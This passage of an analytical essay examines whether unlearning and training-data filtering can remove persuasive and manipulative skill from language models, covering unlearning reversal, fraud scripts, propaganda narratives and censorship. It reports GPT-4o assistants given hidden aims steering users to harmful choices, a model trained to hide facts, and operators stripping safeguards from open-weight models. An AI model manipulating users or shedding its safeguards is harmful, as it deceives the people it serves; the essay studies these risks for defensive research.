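2. Divide the facts at random into five equal groups and retrain the model on four of them.
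3. Ask about the fifth group.

Since the events are unrelated, any dates that come back must have been in the parameters all along.

Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They tuned each method to do little damage to other knowledge. In every case, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

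The 88% is a plain ratio of two accuracies, so a model that knows nothing would still get some credit for lucky guesses. A stricter measure subtracts chance:

recovered share = (accuracy after retraining − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model answers 85% of four-option questions about an old disinformation campaign correctly. Unlearning reduces this to 30%, and retraining on other facts about the campaign raises it to 73%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the recovered share is (73 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 48 / 60, or 80%. The plain ratio would be 73 / 85, or about 86%. If the model knew none of the answers after retraining and scored 25% by guessing, the recovered share would be zero, but the plain ratio would still be about 29%.

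When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until the score on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates. Stronger unlearning could therefore ruin a model for ordinary use without removing the unwanted facts.

The results were different for facts the model learned late. The researchers invented people with random birth years and taught these facts to a finished model in a short extra round of training. Two of the three unlearning methods then removed most of the information, with less than 35% of the accuracy returning. The researchers suspect that extra training makes only superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests of unlearning on newly taught facts will give results that are too optimistic.

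The test can also miss hidden facts if the model hides each one in a different way, because retraining on some might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this problem by training a model to hide some invented birthdays while continuing to answer questions about others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, but they are unsure how far this result applies to more natural cases.

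### Why the test fails for skills

Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover capabilities such as programming, where practice on some tasks helps with others. They had to filter a standard test of weapons knowledge before using it, partly because some questions required skill.

Persuasion has the same problem, so a fair test also needs a model that was never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues show how to build one and suggest using their filtered models to study unlearning.

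For a skill, a developer could replace chance in the formula with the score of such a model. Let *O* be the original model's score, *U* the unlearned model's and *F* the score of a model filtered from the start, all after identical retraining:

surviving share = (U − F) / (O − F)

Suppose, in another invented case, that the original model moves people's opinions by 10 points, the filtered model by 7 and the unlearned model by 9.4. The surviving share is (9.4 − 7) / (10 − 7), or 80%. If the original and filtered models scored the same, the denominator would be zero and the share would be undefined. That result would still mean that the text filtered out had made no lasting contribution to the skill.

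### Whether later methods last longer

Researchers have since tried to build unlearning methods that resist retraining, with limited success. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After searching extensively for the right training settings, they retrained the RepNoise model to the same accuracy that the original model reached with retraining. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers can reverse unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

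Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make such retraining burdensome. Filtering out biology text is a real improvement by that standard, but most unlearning is not. The standard is harder to meet for persuasion because attackers can get the data they need so easily.

A more promising method applies unlearning to one model and then trains a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate its answers. The new model learns the behavior in those answers without the knowledge that unlearning suppressed but did not erase. Rathi and Radford cite work in which this method matched training on harmless data alone. According to O'Brien and colleagues, however, the researchers tried it only on models of up to 500 million parameters and retrained them for no more than 500 steps.

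The old model would first have to stop showing skill at manipulation in anything it wrote, including honest persuasion. Otherwise the new model could learn the skill from that writing.

### Why toxic text is different

Biology and medicine are bodies of knowledge, and results for behaviour are worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. For the claim about behaviours, it cites *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which is about toxic text, and a study of specialised biology models, which Casper and colleagues cite as evidence that filtering fails for niche science topics. Only the first study concerns a behaviour in the ordinary sense, and the second suggests that narrow knowledge can be hard to filter too.

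Other writers draw the line in different places, and where they draw it affects what one should expect for manipulation:

| Where filtering works better | Where it works worse | What this suggests for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad domains (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Narrower behaviours | It might work if a developer removed nearly everything about influencing people |
| Complex harms, such as help with weapons (Bengio and colleagues) | Simple ones, such as offensive text | It might work for a six-month fraud but not for flattery |
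| Precise knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | Tendencies, such as toxicity | It might work for a bank's security procedures but not for a readiness to deceive |

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models were trained on text with toxic and other harmful material filtered out, then trained to behave safely. In both, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on models from one of the studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to retraining. A series of bad examples in the prompt could still get harmful responses from them.

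Those two studies suggest that a model has to understand bad behaviour in order to avoid it. This explanation is incomplete, because ignorance of virology made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore speculate that it applies only to tendencies, which require no precise knowledge. Almost any model that can write fluently can write an insult, so removing insults from its training text takes away little ability and may take away the examples it needs to recognize one. By contrast, a model can learn how a particular virus spreads between mammals only from a small number of documents.

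Persuasive skill is an ability, so unlike toxicity it can be strong in a model that never uses it. But there is no obvious text to remove, as there is for virology, because the skill probably does not come from a small number of documents. Casper and colleagues list harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones as an open question for filtering, and give attacking and defending computer systems as their example.

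They also ask whether a model can learn dangerous abilities from text that a filter has approved. Some research suggests that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. This is the main worry for persuasion, because novels and family arguments contain hints about what influences people.

### Adding persuasion and taking it away

Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by choosing among its drafts, and Chang and colleagues made Qwen more eager to persuade by retraining it. Because such changes can take fairly little effort, it seems natural to hope that a little training could also remove these traits.

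But choosing among drafts did not change the small model's parameters, and Chang and colleagues measured a change in willingness rather than skill. Neither experiment showed that training had given a model a new skill that reversing the training could remove.

Extra training often works in a similar way, by making a model use abilities it already has. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the usual effect of such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities from pre-training. Removing the wrapper restores the earlier model, which still has those abilities. Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays are consistent with this, because unlearning mostly worked on what a short round of training had added and mostly failed on what pre-training had added.

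Making a model unpersuasive also requires more than making it more persuasive. The developer has to deal with every method the model could fall back on, whereas one effective method, such as supplying more facts, is enough to make it more persuasive.

The low cost of adding persuasive skill matters more as a threat to removal. If a developer filtered persuasive skill out of an open-weight model, a fraudster could try to train it back in. It is uncertain how hard this would be. Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models became only slightly more persuasive when trained to imitate persuasive conversations, but they were already persuasive before that training. A filtered model would have more room to improve, though nobody knows how much.

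### An experiment on persuasive skill

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes persuasive skill from a language model and then measures how well the model persuades people. The methods for one already exist. Researchers would train three models of the same size from scratch:

- one on the full text collection;
- one on the collection without manipulative and persuasive passages, found by a token classifier;
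- one on the collection without an equal number of other passages that resemble them in style, such as friendly letters and ordinary arguments.

The third model is essential because removing millions of emotional conversations might make any model worse at talking to people, whether or not the conversations were manipulative. If the second and third models lost the same amount of persuasive skill, the manipulative passages would have contributed no more to that skill than other emotional conversations did.

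All three models would need the same conversational training and no training to refuse, so that refusals could not cause a low score. O'Brien and colleagues' models could not be used as they are, because they have not been trained as chatbots. They should be large enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues' smallest Llama model changed people's opinions with only eight billion parameters.

Each model would then try to persuade people on harmless subjects. To test fraud, the model could try to get an invented password from volunteers who would earn a small bonus for keeping it secret. The volunteers would know that someone might try to trick them, but not when or how. This would test deception against people with something to lose, though it would be a poor imitation of romance fraud.

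The number of volunteers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For the usual statistical standards, the number of people each model has to talk to is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is how much people's scores vary and δ is the difference between two models. If opinions varied by 20 points and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of 2 points, they would need 16 × 400 / 4 = 1,600 people per model. That is 4,800 people in all, far fewer than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment. Training the models would probably cost more than paying the volunteers.

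The researchers would also have to test whether the filtered model could still help honest users, for example by explaining to a pensioner why a caller wants her to hurry, helping a pupil who has misunderstood fractions, and noticing when someone who writes "I'm fine" is not. Finally, they would retrain all three models on increasing amounts of persuasive text, and separately put a fraud manual in the prompt, to see how quickly the differences between the models disappeared.

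If the filtered model persuaded people as well as the other two, the sceptics would be right that the skill does not depend on any text a filter can find. If it got worse at both fraud and teaching, the skill would depend on such text, but a developer could not remove the ability to defraud without also damaging the ability to teach. Roger's proposal would gain support only if the model got worse at obtaining the password, stayed good at teaching fractions, and needed a lot of retraining to recover.

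## What removing narrower material could achieve

A developer could leave persuasive skill in place and remove only particular kinds of documents, such as playbooks for influence operations, scripts for fraud, personal data about likely targets, and the stories that propagandists want people to believe. These are all easier to define than manipulation. But removing a document prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it need it and can't get it some other way. Honest users may also need the documents that are removed.

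### Playbooks for influence operations

A playbook covers the practical side of an operation, such as how to pick an audience, run accounts and get a story into the news. Some playbooks are public, such as DISARM, a catalogue of the techniques that disinformation campaigns use, with a companion list of countermeasures. Others become known when someone leaks a contractor's sales pitch or a campaign's internal plans.

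A developer could find most of this text. Catalogue entries have standard names and numbers, and anyone with a copy of a leaked document can search a training collection for long matching passages. News reports that summarise the documents are harder to find. Ordinary marketing textbooks would remain, and they also explain how to divide up an audience, test messages and schedule posts.

Most honest users of a catalogue like DISARM investigate influence operations. It gives them common terms, so a team in Warsaw can tell whether a team in Taipei has seen the same methods. Removing the catalogue from a model would inconvenience them more than it would an organiser of such operations, who could paste the relevant page into the prompt or have the model look it up. Removing a leaked plan wouldn't hinder the people who wrote it, because they already have it. Among people who want to run influence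 operations, removal would therefore mainly affect beginners who don't know that such documents exist.

Some of what operators ask models to do has little to do with propaganda playbooks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had shut down two influence operations that used ChatGPT. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on NBC News reporting, describes one of them, a Russian-linked network that OpenAI calls Dark Clark. The network ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT to generate reports that discussed salaries and decisions to hire and fire staff. A model trained without propaganda manuals could write those reports just as well.

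### What a list of tactics adds

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, come closest to measuring what a playbook is worth. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all versions of GPT-4o with different instructions:

- The neutral assistant had to help the user.
- The assistant with a hidden aim earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 points for another harmful option and nothing for the best one.
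- The assistant with tactics had the same aim and the same points, plus a list of established manipulation strategies from psychology.

Each participant considered three hypothetical decisions. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options out of ten before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

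| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. The figures in the table come from the results section and fit the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. Their measure, Cohen's *h*, compares two proportions:

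h = 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₂

With 0.614 and 0.283 it gives 0.68, the reported value, while the figures in the abstract give 0.54.

The hidden aim made a large difference and the list of tactics made none that the researchers could detect. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The percentages imply that 38 people used each manipulative assistant for purchases, which makes 114 decisions per assistant. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between 61.4% and 59.6% would be

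1.96 × √(0.614 × 0.386 / 114 + 0.596 × 0.404 / 114) ≈ 0.127

The true effect of the list could therefore be anything from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 11. It may depend on the subject. Compared with the neutral assistant, ratings shifted towards the hidden option by 0.68 standard deviations with the list and 0.48 without it for purchases, and by 0.34 with the list and 0.56 without it for emotional problems.

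The list of tactics may also have made the assistant clumsier. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim.

This suggests that someone running an influence operation would gain little by pasting a playbook into a capable model's prompt. It is weaker evidence about removing playbooks from training data because the model had presumably already learned the tactics, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' tests of tactics. The assistant given a hidden aim but no list also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, and it had the user's personality test scores. A model without those instructions and scores might have gained more from the list.

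### Fraud and phishing scripts

Phishing messages imitate a bank, employer or delivery company to get a password or a payment. They are harder to filter than playbooks because a good one may differ from a genuine message only in the address behind a link. Call scripts that fraudsters share are more distinctive because they include notes on how to handle a suspicious victim. Collections that security researchers have labelled as phishing are the easiest to remove, but the researchers compiled them to train spam filters.

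Banks, police forces and companies that test their staff with mock phishing all need examples of phishing. A model trained without such examples would probably also be worse at helping a man who pastes in a message his mother has received and asks whether it is real.

A thief can easily replace what the developer removes. He gets real messages from his own bank, and can ask a model to rewrite one to give a different reason for contacting the customer. He may not even need a fraud script. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, one harmful option resembled an online scam, with an unusually low price, few or no reviews, and a seller who accepted only pre-orders. The assistant with a hidden aim had no such script, but its instructions gave it points if a user chose this or another harmful product.

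Inside knowledge of how a bank checks its customers would be a better target, but much of it comes from insiders and earlier victims and never appears on the public web, so filtering would remove little of it. The public part tends to be on the bank's own help pages, where customers can learn what its staff will never ask for. Removing those pages would take away some of customers' best protection.

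### Personal data about likely targets

Phone numbers and home addresses follow fixed patterns, so a filter can find many of them without judging anyone's motive. Models memorise such details. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that a large Meta model reliably recalled a public relations firm's phone number and web address when given the firm's name.

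Removing private people's addresses is worth doing for privacy alone, and hardly anyone needs a model to have memorized them. Removing names and biographies is harder to justify, because people have good reasons to ask about a mayor or a company director. A developer would also want to remove leaked lists of people who have already lost money to fraud, which are useful to thieves and almost nobody else.

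Removing this data would probably not hinder an organised operation much, because the operators supply their own data. Philenews' *How AI is becoming a tool of political propaganda*, a Greek-language opinion article, cites work at Vanderbilt University on GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the article, GoLaxy ran influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong with content tailored to particular audiences' political profiles.

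Writers disagree about how much profiles help. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* (2025), writes that research has largely debunked claims about microtargeting, which means sending people political messages based on their personal data. Vinci, a former CIA officer, thinks the main danger is that AI can infer people's beliefs and desires from what they write online and exploit them through sustained engagement, as a case officer would (*A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, 2026). Personalisation has had small effects in experiments, which supports Simon on single messages and short conversations. These results don't refute Vinci, because none of the experiments tested months of contact. But the approach he describes depends on what people reveal during that contact, which the training data doesn't contain.

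### Propaganda narratives in training data

A propaganda narrative is a recurring story that a government or movement wants people to accept, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe. The worry is more that a model will repeat the story to someone who asks an ordinary question than that an operator will ask the model for it.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show how this could happen. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for documents sharing long sequences of words with these articles. They found over 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.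 Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues also gave Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, extra training on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of other web pages. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese before, so it may have been unusually easy to influence.

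Some propagandists seem to write for language models. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) covers a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on a Moscow-based network called Pravda. NewsGuard claimed that the network published falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots' answers, not to reach readers directly. Such material can reach a chatbot through web searches or its training data.

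To look for effects on training, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles to see whether the model would complete them.

| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US–Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 in 2023 | Almost word for word |
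| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Pages with no article text | No |
| English-language pages from the Pravda network | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because their text loaded only when a browser ran a script, and Common Crawl does not run scripts. Glassbridge's operators had accidentally hidden their work from the models. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, since it does its own quality checks. DFRLab used a version of the model without post-training, so the RT result shows that the model had memorised the article, but not that a finished chatbot would tell anyone the laboratories were real.

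*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) gives a reason to expect less from filtering. It argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, and compares seven families of models before and after that stage. Five of the seven post-trained models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English. But all seven showed the same shift before post-training, and post-training did not make it significantly larger on average (p = 0.66). The difference between languages could therefore come partly from the original training text, as Waight and colleagues think, even if most of a model's overall bias comes from post-training. A developer who filtered the text and ignored post-training might remove only a small part of the bias.

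### Recognising a narrative

The simplest filter removes known propaganda sites. It would miss most of what Waight and colleagues found, since only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Matching the text works better when the developer has the originals, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) supplies 118 million articles from state media. But text matching won't catch someone who makes the same argument in their own words.

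In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models recognise a narrative however it is worded. They searched the web in nine languages for twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, and trained annotators judged whether each of 2,183 results supported the narrative or merely discussed it. Agreement between annotators was moderate (0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They disagreed in 25% of cases about whether a document presented the Russian economy as stable despite sanctions, but in only 5% about whether it claimed the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology.

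A list of known propaganda sites found only 35% of the supporting documents, and most of what it flagged was not propaganda. Of the 251 supporting documents it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in *taz*, a German daily, which argued that sanctions had backfired on Europe.

The best model did better. Given English translations, GPT-5.4 found 69% of the 388 supporting documents, and 73% of those it flagged were correct. That is about 268 correct and 99 wrong, which means it wrongly flagged 5.5% of the other documents. This might be acceptable in a sample where 18% of documents support a narrative. But suppose a developer used it on 100,000 political articles, of which 1% did so, and the error rates stayed the same:

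- supporting articles removed: 1,000 × 0.69 = 690
- other articles removed: 99,000 × 0.055 ≈ 5,400

The filter would wrongly remove about eight articles for each one it was meant to catch, and many of those eight would probably be factual reports about the war.

At least one developer has filtered for propaganda anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering Russian-language text by website and by topic, and cites Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted access to sites linked to Russian state media. The argument for filtering by topic is that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates, such as that over gay rights, so what remains online does not show what Russians would write if they were free to.

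### Repeating propaganda and writing it

A model trained on less propaganda may still be just as good at writing it. An operator who wants an article on how sanctions hurt Europe can put that claim in the request. The model then needs facts about energy prices and the ability to write a newspaper column, and no sensible developer would remove either. Filtering training data also can't remove stories that haven't been invented yet. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, for example, Dark Clark spread a fake recording in which a water company employee supposedly said that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water.

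Filtering narratives is therefore mainly a way to protect people who ask a model about the news. Its advantage over filtering the other targets is that these people have no reason to restore what a developer removed, as a thief would with fraud scripts. Someone asking about sanctions won't paste in a state newspaper article first. A model can still find the narrative through web search, though DFRLab points out that a company can block known sites from its chatbot's search results.

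Developers would have to test the two effects separately. One test would measure how often a model repeats a false narrative in reply to ordinary questions. The other would prompt the model to argue for the narrative and measure how many readers the argument convinces. Waight and colleagues' training experiment was a test of the first kind, so it doesn't show whether the extra training also made Llama 2's arguments more persuasive.

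### Estimating the harm avoided

For material that operators use deliberately, a rough estimate needs only three quantities:

harm avoided = H × d × s

*H* is the harm from operations that use the model, *d* is the share of that harm that depends on the removed text, and *s* is the share of the dependent harm that comes from operators who cannot supply the text themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frauds assisted by a model cost victims £100 million a year, that 20% of this depends on fraud scripts in the training data, and that *s* is 10%. Removing the scripts would then save

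£100 million × 0.20 × 0.10 = £2 million

Calculating *s* by counting operators would overstate the saving, because the biggest operators are also the most likely to have their own material. Suppose ten experienced gangs cost victims £9 million each and a hundred beginners cost them £100,000 each. Beginners make up 91% of the operators but cause only 10% of the harm. If only the beginners lack their own scripts, counting operators would give a saving of about £18 million, nine times the correct figure.

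Beginners may depend on the scripts more than gangs do. If half the harm beginners cause depends on the scripts, the saving rises to £5 million. It can't exceed £10 million, the total harm beginners cause.

Operators can also switch to a model that still contains the text. ynet's *The "bot armies" of Iran and China* (2026), an Israeli article relaying New York Times reporting, says that state and commercial operators have used Chinese open-weight models to run fake accounts. The operators removed the models' safeguards and connected them to software that opens accounts and posts automatically. If 80% of the beginners in the example could switch to such a model, the saving would fall from £2 million to £400,000. One company filtering its own models therefore achieves much less than an agreement among all developers would, and even under an agreement, models that people have already downloaded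 would remain available.

### What limits real operations

The value of *d* depends on whether operations fail for lack of good tactics. Recent evidence suggests that many fail because they don't reach anyone or because nobody trusts them.

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), for example, reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million for the November 2026 midterms, while Russia, Iran and others ran covert campaigns. The results were broadly what the polls had predicted. Three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, says an operation must first reach people, and he thinks most small ones fail to do so. Experts also warned that some interference may not have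 come to light, and a result that matches the polls is weak evidence that nobody changed their vote.

The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report solved part of this problem by inventing journalists. It used at least seven false identities to place or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets. 24 Chasa reports that the articles often drew little reaction on social media. Dark Clark seems to have had more impact, since officials and news organisations felt the need to refute its stories. It worked largely through local employees who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they worked for a Russian group. Organisers can get the idea of setting up a false think tank from a playbook, but they still have to find the money and staff.

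Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though the text costs almost nothing to produce.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) weighs the same contrast and gives the lack of visible effects in the world more weight than the experiments in which AI beat professionals. Linch guesses that current systems fall between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. Giving more weight to the lack of visible effects is reasonable,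 but that lack has several possible causes. Companies' safeguards may have stopped some operations, and others may have gone unnoticed.

Linch also describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich covertly posted replies written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views. The replies changed more minds than those of about 98% of users, partly through invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The experiment was widely condemned, but it suggests that a model can be persuasive once it has willing readers.

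AI may make it easier to gain reach and trust. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You Online* (2026) summarises a paper in *Science* which warns that swarms of AI-controlled personas could join real communities, build credibility over time and make an opinion look widespread. Nobody has fully built such a swarm, but an Israeli company may have made an early attempt. According to ynet, it bought about 10,000 accounts and let a model run about 1,000 of them. The company's co-founder said this was defensive research and denied running an influence campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts, and removed most of them automatically.

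If swarms become the main threat, information about how platforms detect fake accounts could be a better target for removal than psychological tactics, because it is more technical and fewer people need it. But platforms already keep much of it secret, and a swarm could learn some of the rest by tracking which of its accounts get banned.

Reach is a smaller obstacle for fraud than for election campaigns. An election campaign that sends 100,000 messages and persuades five people has failed, but a scam with the same results may be very profitable if those five people hand over their savings.

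### Weaker detection and teaching

Removal can also make a model worse at protecting people. Suppose a bank uses a model to warn customers about suspicious messages, and the warnings prevent £50 million of fraud a year. If removing fraud scripts from the model made the warnings 5% less effective, customers would lose another £2.5 million a year, more than the £2 million that removal saved in the earlier example.

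A language model may need to have read propaganda to detect it. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, language models not trained on the task beat smaller classifiers trained on the annotators' labels. The researchers think this is partly because there were few labelled examples and the language models could draw on knowledge from pre-training. Filtering might remove some of that knowledge. The loss could be small when the prompt tells the model which narrative to look for, as it did in these tests, but an investigator who doesn't yet know the narrative couldn't give the model that information.

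Removing state media would also make the model less useful to history teachers, journalists and fact-checkers. A pupil who asks what RT claimed about laboratories in Ukraine needs to know the claim as well as the evidence against it. Developers could instead keep state media in the training data and put a note before each article that names the outlet and the government behind it, much as Lee and colleagues marked hazardous sentences in biology. The model could then learn what the government claims without learning it as fact. Nobody appears to have tested this on propaganda, and the training data would still contain unlabelled copies.

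### The censorship objection

A government can use the same filter to hide a massacre that a developer uses to remove fraud scripts. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for controlling models serve whoever decides what counts as harmful. They consider a use to be misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision.

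Filtering before training takes more money and expertise than the other methods considered, but it changes a model most deeply. Users can get past refusals with jailbreaks, which some people see as a safeguard for freedom, like software for getting around internet censorship. But jailbreaks can't recover information that a model never learned. This durability makes filtering attractive to censors as well as to people defending against weapons.

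Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that Chinese companies already filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Such lists work for a named event, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Removing a point of view requires a classifier that distinguishes claims an author supports from claims the author only reports, and better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. Tonneau and colleagues want to improve this kind of classification to detect Russian propaganda, but a government could use it to find criticism of itself. The censorship objection is therefore much stronger against filtering narratives than against filtering phone numbers or fraud scripts.

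Ball and Hackemann discuss one reply, that censors don't need these tools because a government can ban foreign models. Another reply is that courts and laws in democracies limit what governments and companies can do. Ball and Hackemann answer that these limits depend on the rule of law and on a state's ability to check what a model contains, and many countries have no such laws.

A better reply is that leaving the training data alone isn't neutral. Censorship has already removed one side of many debates from the web, and Ball and Hackemann accept that this is why some Western models give censored answers when people use them in Chinese. A developer who refuses to filter leaves the censoring governments' choices in place. This justifies doing something about state media, but not necessarily deleting it, since a developer could also add the missing side or label the source.

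Ball and Hackemann do not want research on controlling models to stop, but they ask developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors. They also want enough competition that users can choose another model. A developer that filters political text could publish the list of blocked sites and let outsiders inspect a sample of the deleted documents. Topic filters need this scrutiny most, because a filter that removes Kremlin press releases about the war could also remove essays by Russians who oppose it.
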